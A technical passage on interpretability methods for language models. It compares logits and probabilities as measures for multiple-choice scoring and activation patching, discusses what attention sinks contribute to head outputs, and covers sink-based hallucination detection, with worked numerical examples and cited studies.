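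When B's logit falls to 0, A's probability rises from 0.47 to 0.79 even though A's logit hasn't changed. Someone who saw only P(A) might conclude that A's logit had risen. In the last row A's logit does rise, and P(A) ends up the same.

The other probabilities help distinguish the two cases. A is 7.4 times as probable as "other" both before and after B's logit falls, so A has gained only on B. After A's logit rises, A is 31 times as probable as "other", so it has gained on both B and "other". However, because of shift invariance, even the full set of probabilities cannot show whether B's logit fell or the other two logits rose by the same amount.

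### Class scores and class probabilities

Researchers met this problem in image classifiers before they met it in language models. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to show what a network had learned about each of 1,000 classes of image. Their method starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels to find an image $I$ that maximizes

$$S_c(I) - \lambda\,\|I\|^2$$

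where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ before the softmax and the second term keeps the pixel values small. They chose the score over the probability because the method could have raised the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. The derivative of the log-probability shows how:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}$$

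The sum is the average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. An image optimized for the probability of "dog" could therefore fill with features that count against "wolf". When Simonyan and colleagues tried optimizing the probability anyway, they judged by eye that the results "were not visually prominent" and took this as confirmation, without measuring it.

The same choice affects saliency maps, which their paper computes from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. In a photograph of a dog next to a cat, a map for the probability of "dog" could highlight the cat, because altering the cat's pixels would lower the "cat" score and so raise the probability of "dog". A map for the "dog" score would highlight the cat only if the cat's pixels affected that score directly. The score is better for finding what looks like a dog to the network, and the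 probability is better for finding why the network classified the photograph as "dog" rather than "cat".

### Answers with many names

Multiple-choice tests of language models have a related problem. Testers commonly calculate the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable option as the model's answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it may end up less probable than "Puddle".

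Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to competition for a finite amount of probability. But the fixed total alone cannot put the options in the wrong order, because deleting "Bathtub" and rescaling would multiply the probability of every listed option by the same factor. "Whirlpool bath" loses because the model splits the probability of one idea across several strings, and the test counts only one of them. Adding the probabilities of all the synonyms would solve the problem, but a complete list is rarely available.

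Their correction instead compares how probable an answer is after the question with how probable it is after a short neutral text, such as "? the answer is:". They call it domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI$_{\text{DC}}$:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral text})$$

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral text, while "Puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0002. The question makes "Whirlpool bath" 1,000 times as probable and "Puddle" only 10 times, so the correction selects "Whirlpool bath".

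Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63% to 87% of 16 tests. The table shows some results for the largest GPT-3 model, including a common alternative that averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens.

| Test | Probability | Average per token | PMI$_{\text{DC}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
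| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction does badly when an option's own probability is a useful clue. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd sentences in themselves, and dividing by the probability after a neutral text removes that evidence. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and the correction lowers their scores because they are common.

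To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA. The original version uses the probability of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version uses the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is then the same for every option, so an option isn't penalised for rare wording. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, which makes the answer about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, both wordings gave about −12.

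They conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does worse. The accuracy figures support this only weakly. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the eight models, but lowered it in three, including the largest. The correction raised accuracy on the original questions by an average of 2.9 points. Reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide part of the effect, but the correction could also help for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

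### Measuring the competition

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much synonyms could matter. They add up the probabilities of the listed options. Whatever remains is the most that synonyms could hold, so synonyms cannot change the model's choice if

$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell) < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

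If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", the total for that answer would be only 0.45.

Showing the model the options in the prompt largely removes the competition from synonyms. With two worked examples in that format, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the answers of instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. But higher probability on the options did not always come with higher accuracy. Across prompts for MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the rank correlation between that probability and accuracy was 1.00 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 but −0.84 for a smaller GPT-3 model without instruction tuning.

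The combined probability of the answer options mostly reflects whether the model has picked up the format. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised this probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points, but raised accuracy by about 12 points.

PMI$_{\text{DC}}$ always improved accuracy when the prompt did not show the options, but generally reduced it in the strongest models when the prompt did show them. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that an option that is the right answer to many questions gets a lower corrected score on each of them, because it is probable after a neutral text.

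More recent work is consistent with a limited role for the correction. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on versions of models saved at different stages of training. One criterion was how far the best model scored above chance, relative to the noise in the scores. PMI did better than the alternatives in 66% of otherwise identical comparisons among models with two billion parameters, but in 17% among three models with seven to nine billion. Researchers still use PMI selectively. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC, but divides the score by answer length for HellaSwag, ARC Easy and several others.

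The choice of scoring rule can change which answer a model appears to give. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules, including PMI, selected the same option only 58% to 63% of the time. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that the usual scores still depend on the exact wording of the reference answer, even when another phrasing means the same thing.

### Measuring the effect of swapped activations

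Interpretability researchers face the same choice of measure when they test which components of a model matter. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, save a component's output, and insert it into a run on another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". If inserting a component's output from the clean run makes the model answer "Paris" in the corrupted run, that component probably carries information about the landmark.

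The effect could be the change in the probability of "Paris" or the change in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Researchers usually rescale the logit difference:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

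One argument for logit differences is that they are unaffected by components that raise the logits of both answers equally. Consider the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". A head that raises the logits of all names equally would make "Mary" more probable, but it would not change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

Another argument is that components add up. The final vector is the sum of what all the components wrote, so, apart from a rescaling step at the end,

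$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot\sum_c o_c$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the unembedding vectors of the two answers. Each component contributes a definite amount to the difference. Its effect on the probability depends on what the others have already done. Adding 2 to a logit could raise a probability from 0.001 to 0.007 or from 0.27 to 0.73. Near certainty the effect almost disappears, because with two possible outputs a gap of 5 already gives 0.993. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore consider logits and their differences a more natural unit for transformers, though they note that a later component can react to what an earlier one wrote.

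Using the two measures can lead to different conclusions about where a model stores the same knowledge. Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time, for 145 pairs of factual prompts. They compared the total effect at the last token of the subject (such as the name of a landmark) with the total effect at its middle tokens. The table gives the ratio of these two effects.

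| How they corrupted the subject | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters much more when measured by probability, which agrees with an influential earlier claim about where models recall facts. Switching to logit difference makes its lead small in one case and reverses it in the other. The earlier claim therefore depends partly on the measure, although this disagreement does not show which measure is right.

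### Components that lower the right answer

Zhang and Nanda's strongest evidence against using probability as a metric concerns components that make the right answer less likely. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the model worse at the task with John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping the repeated name, which left the right answer with an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability cannot go below zero, no patch could lower this average by more than 0.03.

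Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall in probability of about 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it was not detected by that measure. Using the logit difference detected both heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right answer's probability fell to 0.0005 before any patch. Using probability then detected neither head, while using the logit difference still detected both.

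If a head lowers the right answer's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the logit difference falls by 1, whatever the right answer's starting probability. The probability falls by 0.23 if it started at 0.50, by 0.019 if it started at 0.03, and by about 0.0003 if it started at 0.0005.

Logit difference has since become the usual choice. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopts it on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the change in logit difference between clean and corrupted prompts canonical for this kind of analysis. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also lists probability differences and KL divergence as measures in use. KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with the original, so it also reflects changes in tokens the researcher didn't choose to measure.

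The choice of measure does not always matter much. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies vectors that researchers add to a model to change whether it refuses requests. Such a vector could affect many tokens, so the paper checks its logit differences against a version of KL divergence and finds similar results.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines a fast approximation that uses gradients to estimate each patch's effect. In one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, the average error was 38.9% for logit differences and 40.9% for probabilities, and the margins of uncertainty overlapped widely. A correction for curvature reduced the errors to 11.8% and 15.4%. The softmax adds some curvature, but most of the original error came from elsewhere in the model.

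Even a good measure can give an incomplete result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recommends logit differences for the reasons above, but reports that each combination of measure and corruption method finds a different, incomplete set of the heads involved in the task with John and Mary.

### Which logit moved?

In the first table of this section, the logit difference between A and B rises by 2 when B falls and by 1.43 when A rises. We can't tell from the increase alone which logit changed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can make a harmful patch look helpful. A corrupted prompt usually leaves the wrong answer with a high logit, so a patch that merely disrupts the model may lower that logit and raise the logit difference.

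Suppose that in the corrupted run "Paris" has a logit of 0 and "Rome" has 6, and that the logit difference in the clean run is 6. A disruptive patch lowers "Rome" to 3 and leaves "Paris" at 0. The logit difference rises from −6 to −3, an effect of 3/12, or 0.25, which would make it look as if the patch had restored a quarter of the model's knowledge. If the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 148, the probability of "Paris" rises only from 0.002 to 0.006. Reporting this probability as well would show that the model is still very unlikely to answer "Paris".

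A raw logit can mislead because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A patch could therefore raise the logit of "Paris" without changing any probability. Simonyan and colleagues' method, which searches for an image that maximises the raw score of one class, has the same weakness, since an image could in principle raise the scores of all 1,000 classes together.

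Subtracting the vocabulary's average logit removes any constant added to all the logits and gives the centred log-ratios of the probabilities. A token's centred logit still changes when another token's logit changes, but the effect is smaller in a larger vocabulary. With three outputs, A, B and "other", lowering B's logit from 2 to 0 raises A's centred logit from 0.67 to 1.33, although only B's logit has changed. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same change would raise A's centred logit by 0.00004. But the average then depends mostly on tokens that the model would almost never write. A patch that lowered the logits of half the vocabulary by 2 would raise the centred logits of all the remaining tokens by 1, yet the output would hardly change if the lowered tokens already had negligible probability.

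A smaller reference group avoids this. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options. This comparison is meant to include components that help by lowering the wrong answers' logits, so it does not distinguish them from components that raise the correct answer's logit.

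Comparing an answer's logit with several others, one at a time, gives more information. In the example, when B's logit falls, A gains 2 on B and nothing on "other", which suggests that B's logit fell. When A's logit rises, A gains 1.43 on both. If an answer gains equally on many unrelated alternatives, the simplest explanation is that its own logit has risen.

Comparing the correct answer with several alternatives also reduces the risk of choosing the wrong rival. For example, "Paris" could overtake "Rome" while the model's answer was "London". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures the correct answer's margin over the strongest of several candidates, which would be negative here if "London" were among them. However, the strongest rival can change from one prompt to the next, so the margin may not always compare the same pair of words.

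Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, because each takes little compute compared with running the model, and checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Zhang and Nanda's results support that preference for components that may make the right answer less likely. The probability is still needed to check whether a patch may simply have damaged the model.

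If an answer has several known forms, a logit difference can include all of them. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for the four opposite words, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. In 59% of its examples, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1, so changes in probability were negligible while changes in the log-ratio remained visible. The changes in the log-ratio may be good evidence about the model's internal workings, but many would not have changed its answer.

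### When probability is the right measure

A logit difference can change greatly with little practical effect. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-odds rise by 4.6, but a user would still almost never see it. A rise from 0.47 to 0.79 adds only 1.4 to the log-odds, but a model that samples from its probabilities will give the answer 79 times in 100 instead of 47. Someone predicting what users will see doesn't need to know whether the answer's own logit rose or a rival's fell.

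If several continuations would have the same consequence, their probabilities should be added. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) measures how patches affect a model's reading of an idiom by adding the probabilities of continuations that fit the figurative meaning and, separately, those of continuations that fit the literal one.

Probability is also the right measure for calibration, which asks whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Answers with a probability of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, analyze a common way to correct overconfident models, which multiplies all logits by a positive number $\beta$. The new probabilities are

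$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{\beta}}{\sum_m p_m^{\beta}}$$

With logits of 2, 0 and 0, the top answer has a probability of 0.79. If such answers are correct only 58% of the time, multiplying the logits by $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the probability to 0.58. The order of the answers, and therefore the model's accuracy, stays the same. The logit difference falls from 2 to 1, but we can tell that this was the right adjustment only by comparing the probabilities with actual results.

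The probability of the correct answer can also be useful for following a model's progress during training. It can rise gradually before that answer overtakes the others, whereas accuracy doesn't change until then. Qian and colleagues found that this probability was a better indicator than the alternatives in 93% of comparisons for models with two billion parameters, but in only 63% for larger models. Part of the rise during training may come from learning what kind of answer to give, since Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a model can put much more probability on the listed options without becoming better at choosing among them.

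## Whether attention on sink tokens affects the output

In many heads of a large language model, most of the attention goes to a sink token. An interpreter can delete the sink from an attention map and rescale the other weights to sum to one if this attention has no effect on the output, but otherwise deleting it hides part of what the head computes. The evidence suggests that the sink's share of attention mainly controls how much the head adds from all the other tokens. The vector that the sink adds is usually small and nearly constant, but many models still depend on it.

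In the "Paris is" example, the head's output was (0.18, 0.60). Removing the start marker's contribution and leaving the other weights alone gives (0.10, 0.60), which is nearly the same. Also rescaling the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 gives (0.50, 3.00), which is almost five times as long as the original output. The start marker therefore affects this output mainly by taking 80% of the attention away from the other tokens, since its own vector adds little.

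### Heads that wait for a trigger

Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for separators in BERT and Gu and colleagues found for the first token in Llama-3-8B, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on such a token adds very little to the output.

Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, that attends to apostrophes and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise.

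Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head dormant on inputs where it attends mostly to a sink and adds little, and active on the others. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of characters. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, it was a copy of the character before that trigger. The head learned to do the copying and attended to the start marker the rest of the time. When Guo and colleagues removed the head's output, the model did worse than random guessing at copying, but its other predictions were unaffected. (Ran-Milo later proved that a softmax head needs a sink to solve a similar task.)

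Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but to many different tokens in computer code. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but barely affected its predictions on Wikipedia.

This is good evidence that a head with a large sink share can be unimportant for a given text. But the experiment removed the whole head, including the small contributions from the other tokens. If the sink's vector cancels those contributions, removing the sink alone might do harm even though removing the whole head would not.

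Guo and colleagues' own analysis of the copying task predicts such a cancellation. In their simplified model, the sink has an attention score of $\alpha$ and a value vector $\beta$. The other $M$ tokens have scores of zero, and $w$ is the sum of their value vectors. When there is no trigger, the head's output is

$$o = \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + w}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

The model's error is provably lowest when $\beta = -e^{-\alpha}w$, which makes the output exactly zero. (Adding the same number to every entry of $\beta$ works too, because the final softmax ignores it.) If the sink has 90% of the attention, its value vector is one ninth as long as the average value vector of the other tokens and points in the opposite direction. A researcher who removed only the sink would leave a tenth of that average in the output. The cancellation is exact only because the proof assumes that every position sees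 the same mix of tokens, which is not true of real text.

### A small vector that opposes the others

Cunningham and Cirone found similar opposition in trained language models. The first token's projected value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while later tokens had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. This weak opposition becomes stronger when a head averages many later tokens' vectors, because averaging removes much of what differs between them and keeps the direction they share. For an even average of many vectors of equal length, these figures imply that the cosine with the first token's vector would be about −0.45.

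This opposition affects the length of the head's output. Let $s$ be the sink's share of the attention, $u_0$ its projected value vector, and $\bar u$ the average of the content vectors, weighted by their rescaled attention. Then

$$\|o\|^2 = s^2\|u_0\|^2 + 2s(1-s)\,u_0\cdot\bar u + (1-s)^2\|\bar u\|^2$$

Suppose that there are many content tokens with equal weights and vectors of length 1, and that the sink's vector has length 0.2. With the cosines above, the output has these lengths:

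| Sink's share | Length of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 |

The output is shortest when the sink's share of the attention, $s$, is 0.75, and it is equally long at 0.50 and 1. Cunningham and Cirone found the same kind of curve in a head of Llama-3.1-8B, with the shortest outputs at sink shares well below 1. The head multiplies the content by $1-s$, so a larger sink share always leaves less of the content in the output, even when the output gets longer.

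Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the sink's vector matters by shrinking the first token's value vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and running the model on 128 passages of web text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose steadily as the vector shrank. Head outputs of small magnitude also turned toward the average direction of the content vectors. They conclude that the sink actively suppresses information by cancelling the drift that many small attention weights would otherwise produce together.

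The rise in perplexity shows that the model uses the sink's vector. But later layers may have adapted to a vector that is always there, in which case removing it would raise perplexity even if it were the same for every prompt.

### Replacing the sink's contribution with a constant

大橋, 木谷 and colleagues tested this possibility in five models in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈* (2026; roughly, "Interpreting attention sinks as bias terms"). They divided each attention layer's output into the part from the first token and the part from all the others. In most layers, the first token's part was 20% to 50% as long as the other part. It was also nearly constant, with variation making up about 1% to 10% of its average squared length.

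They then replaced the first token's contribution in every layer with an average calculated from other texts. For comparison, they also deleted the contribution without replacing it.

| Model | Original perplexity | Rise with constant | Rise with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.94 | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.00 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | 6.81 | 58.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
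| Qwen3-8B | 10.44 | 7.31 | 4.94 |

In Mistral and Llama 2, replacing the sink's contribution with the constant works almost as well as keeping it, while deleting it does clear damage. These models therefore need the sink's vector, but almost nothing in it depends on the prompt. Deletion damages Pythia even more, and the constant repairs most, but not all, of that damage. In the two Qwen models, using the constant is worse than deleting the contribution without replacing it.

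大橋 and colleagues suggest that sinks act as a bias term, a built-in constant, in models whose attention layers lack one. Mistral and Llama 2 lack bias terms, while Pythia and Qwen2.5 have them. But Qwen3 also lacks them, and the constant harmed it the most. Nearly all of that harm came from the first 30% of its layers. In its middle and final layers, the constant did not raise perplexity, while deletion raised it by 0.63 in the middle layers and 2.13 in the final ones.

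One possible reason is that the replacement may have disrupted the formation of the sink. It also changes what the first token receives from itself, and Sun and colleagues found that this token acquires its extreme entries in the early layers. Another possible reason is that the experiment averaged over whole layers and all positions, so a head that gives the sink 0.95 of its attention at most positions and 0.10 at a trigger would get almost the full constant at the trigger too.

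### Sinks as a limit on mixing

The experiment with constants didn't change the other tokens' weights, so it didn't test what happens when the sink stops taking attention away from them. Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink helps mainly by taking this attention away, because a head that attends mostly to a sink mixes very little information between tokens. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and with enough layers or a long enough text, it can lead to what they call over-mixing, where the tokens' vectors become too similar for the model to tell them apart.

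They measure mixing by how much a small change to the input vector of token $i$ can alter the final vector of token $j$. For a model with $L$ layers, they prove that

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar a^{(\ell)}$$

A path is a route from token $i$ to token $j$ that takes one step in each layer. The number $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention on that step, summed over heads, plus a term for steps that stay at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

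Because the weights multiply, a sink has a larger effect on longer routes. If it takes 80% of the attention in every head, the other weights are one fifth of what they would have been without it. A change that passes through two heads then arrives at 1/25 of its strength, and one that passes through three heads at 1/125. The bound is only an upper limit, though, and it leaves out how changing a token alters the attention weights.

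Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the model. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker, but removing it may have damaged the model in other ways. In small models they trained themselves, the result depended on whether the marker had always come first during training.

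| Start marker in training | Start marker in testing | Sink heads | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | Present | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first | Removed | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Not fixed in first place | Present | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Not fixed in first place | Absent | 65.15% | 2.70 |

A model that has learned to rely on the marker loses both its sinks and most of its ability to predict text when the marker is missing. If Gemma is such a model, the perturbation test compared a working model with a broken one. The wider spread would then still be consistent with over-mixing, but it would be weak evidence that a working model needs sinks to prevent over-mixing.

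The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, the proportion of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. (Barbero and colleagues also describe the 405-billion result as almost 80% of the attention going to the start marker, but they measured the proportion of heads, which implies that the marker received at least 63% of the attention on average.) Among models with 120 million parameters, those trained on passages of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, and those trained on longer passages had many. These trends fit the theory, but they would also arise if larger models had more specialized heads that are rarely needed.

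Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that sinks play a different active role, as fixed points that a model uses to locate all the other tokens, like the origin of a coordinate system. Part of their evidence is that attention forms star-shaped patterns around the sinks. But any token that most others attend to is the center of a star, so this pattern would also appear if sinks only absorbed unneeded attention.

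### Later sinks and what they may carry

The evidence so far mostly concerns the first token, which cannot receive information from the rest of the prompt under a causal mask. A comma or full stop that acts as a sink comes after other text, so it could carry information about that text.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, argue that models use later sinks to label groups of tokens. In this mechanism, which they call "catch, tag, and release", a sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the sink's vector to each of them as a tag, and later layers use the tag to find the group again. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, an open language model from Microsoft, they found two sinks in the same prompt. The head's outputs clustered by which sink each token had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible 14 layers later.

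They show how this could work with a model that has to average only the numbers after a separator. Each number $x_i$ starts as the vector $(x_i, -1)$, and the separator starts as $(0, -t)$, where $t$ is large. The attention score between a number and the separator is their dot product, $t$, so every later number attends almost entirely to the separator, and the head adds roughly $(0, t)$ to each of them. The second layer then attends only to tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries. The causal mask prevents numbers before the separator from attending to it, so they never get a large second entry.

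An interpreter who deleted the separator from the first layer's attention map would miss the step that makes the answer possible. The separator's value vector is also very long, unlike that of a sink in a dormant head. The construction shows that a model can use a sink this way, and the clusters in Phi-3 show that the tags survive, but neither shows that Phi-3 uses the tags. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by compressing the model with several methods. A method that preserved the structure behind the sinks kept more of the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt than two others that lost some of the sinks. This is only weak support, because the methods differ in many other ways.

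Sun and colleagues' results imply that such sinks can hold only limited information, at least in Llama 2 7B. In that model, periods and newlines that become sinks acquire the same extreme entries as the first token. After the model rescales them, their vectors have cosines close to 1 with one another, so most of what distinguished them is gone. Two such sinks would therefore add almost the same tag, which could still show which tokens attended to a sink, but not which sink it was or what text came before it.

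大橋 and colleagues mention the interpretation that sinks in image models are registers, where the model temporarily stores information. In vision-language models, however, most of the evidence suggests that attention on image sinks has little effect on the output. *VisiPruner* found short value vectors at visual sinks, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues made edits that stopped image sinks from drawing attention, which almost never changed the answers.

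### Detecting hallucinations from sinks

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found that sinks can help predict whether an answer is wrong. A token's sink score in each head is the average attention it receives from its own position and all later ones. Their detector, SinkProbe, feeds the few highest scores from each head into a logistic regression. It performed best in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually beating the next-best attention-based method by less than 2%.

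The highest score almost always belonged to a token in the prompt, typically the start marker. Lower-ranked sinks were often in the model's answer, especially for mathematics problems, and including them improved the detector considerably. Binkowski and colleagues also report that the detector relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors. Their evidence is that the detector's most important layers were often those where the lengths of attention outputs differed most between wrong and correct answers. If they are right, the sinks useful to the detector are mostly not the ones that switch heads off.

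The scores may also reflect the length of the answer. If a head spread its attention evenly, the first token's sink score would be 0.052 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.029 in one of 200. The last token's score is the attention it gives itself, so a token near the end can rank as a sink without attracting much attention from other tokens. These effects don't make the detector less useful, but they make it harder to conclude that sinks cause hallucinations. Binkowski and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest changing the sinks to test for a causal link.

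### The sink's share as a switch

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers treat the sink's share of attention and its vector separately. For a first-token sink, the vector is nearly the same in every prompt, so a high share doesn't mean that the head is using the token's content. But the share varies with the prompt, and it determines how much weight is left for the other tokens. When the share falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the factor scaling the head's content contribution quadruples from 0.05 to 0.20, although a heat map would show a bright first column in both cases.

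Experiments with gates support this reading. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model, some with a gate that scales the attention output. When the gate depended on the current token's vector, which contains information from the context, sinks became much rarer and perplexity hardly changed. When the gate depended only on the token's position or its original embedding, strong sinks remained. Models therefore seem to stop forming sinks when they have another way to adjust the attention output based on context. This also explains how sinks can be unnecessary in general but essential to a model that has learned to use them.

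To find out what a particular sink does, researchers would have to change one head at a time, and change the sink's share of attention separately from its value vector. Four such changes would answer most of the question.

| Change to one head | What damage would show |
|---|---|
| Replace the sink's contribution with its average and keep the other weights | The contribution carries information about the prompt |
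| Delete the sink's contribution and keep the other weights | The model needs the sink's vector |
| Fix the sink's share at its average and keep the proportions among the other tokens | The model uses the share as a switch |
| Delete the sink and rescale the other weights | Dropping the sink from a map misrepresents the head |

If the sink only switches the head off, the first change should do almost no harm and the third should do a lot. If the sink instead tags tokens, the first change should do harm, because giving every token the same average tag would erase the difference between those that attended to the sink and those that didn't. If the damage from the first change could come from either the share or the vector, repeating it with only the vector averaged would show which.

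The test texts have to include some where the head is active. For the code head in Llama 2 7B, a test on Wikipedia alone would probably find that fixing the sink token's share of attention made little difference, because that share hardly varies there. On a mixture of prose and code, fixing it would give the head too much content from the prose and too little from the code.

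## Which measure predicts what happens when the model is changed

Attention weights, vector lengths, log-ratios and contribution weights can rank the same tokens differently. Researchers test which of them reflects a model's behavior by removing tokens or heads, or changing attention scores, and observing the output. Measures that include the value vectors usually predict the effect of removing content tokens better than attention weights do, but the result depends on how the tokens are removed and whether sinks are included. No method of comparing attention rows has reliably identified which heads a model can do without.

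### One row under four measures

Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to a sink, 0.15 to token A and 0.05 to token B. Their projected value vectors are (−0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), so the output is (0.07, 0.15).

| Measure | Sink | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Weight × length | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Contribution weight | −0.20 | 0.38 | 0.82 |

The sink has the largest attention weight, followed by A and then B. Contribution weights reverse this order. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector makes A and B equal, and both larger than the sink. A has three times B's attention weight, so the log-ratio of A to B is 1.10 before this multiplication and 0 after it. B has a larger contribution weight than A because the sink's vector cancels about half of what A adds and none of what B adds.

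Contribution weights sum to one, so they depend on each other just as attention weights do. If B's vector doubles to (0, 6), A's contribution weight falls from 0.38 to 0.11, although A still adds the same vector to the output. Someone comparing two prompts by contribution weights could conclude that A had become less important when only B had changed. Weight times length avoids this problem as long as nobody rescales it, since A's value stays at 0.15.

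Log-ratios don't solve this problem, because a negative contribution weight has no logarithm. Taking absolute values would treat a token that cancels a fifth of the output the same as one that supplies a fifth. Even the ratio between two positive contribution weights depends on the other tokens in the row. With the sink present, A's contribution weight is 0.47 times B's. Without the sink's vector, the output is (0.15, 0.15), and A and B contribute half each. The ratio changes because each contribution weight is measured along the direction of the output, which depends on all the tokens.

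### How value weighting and log-ratios are related

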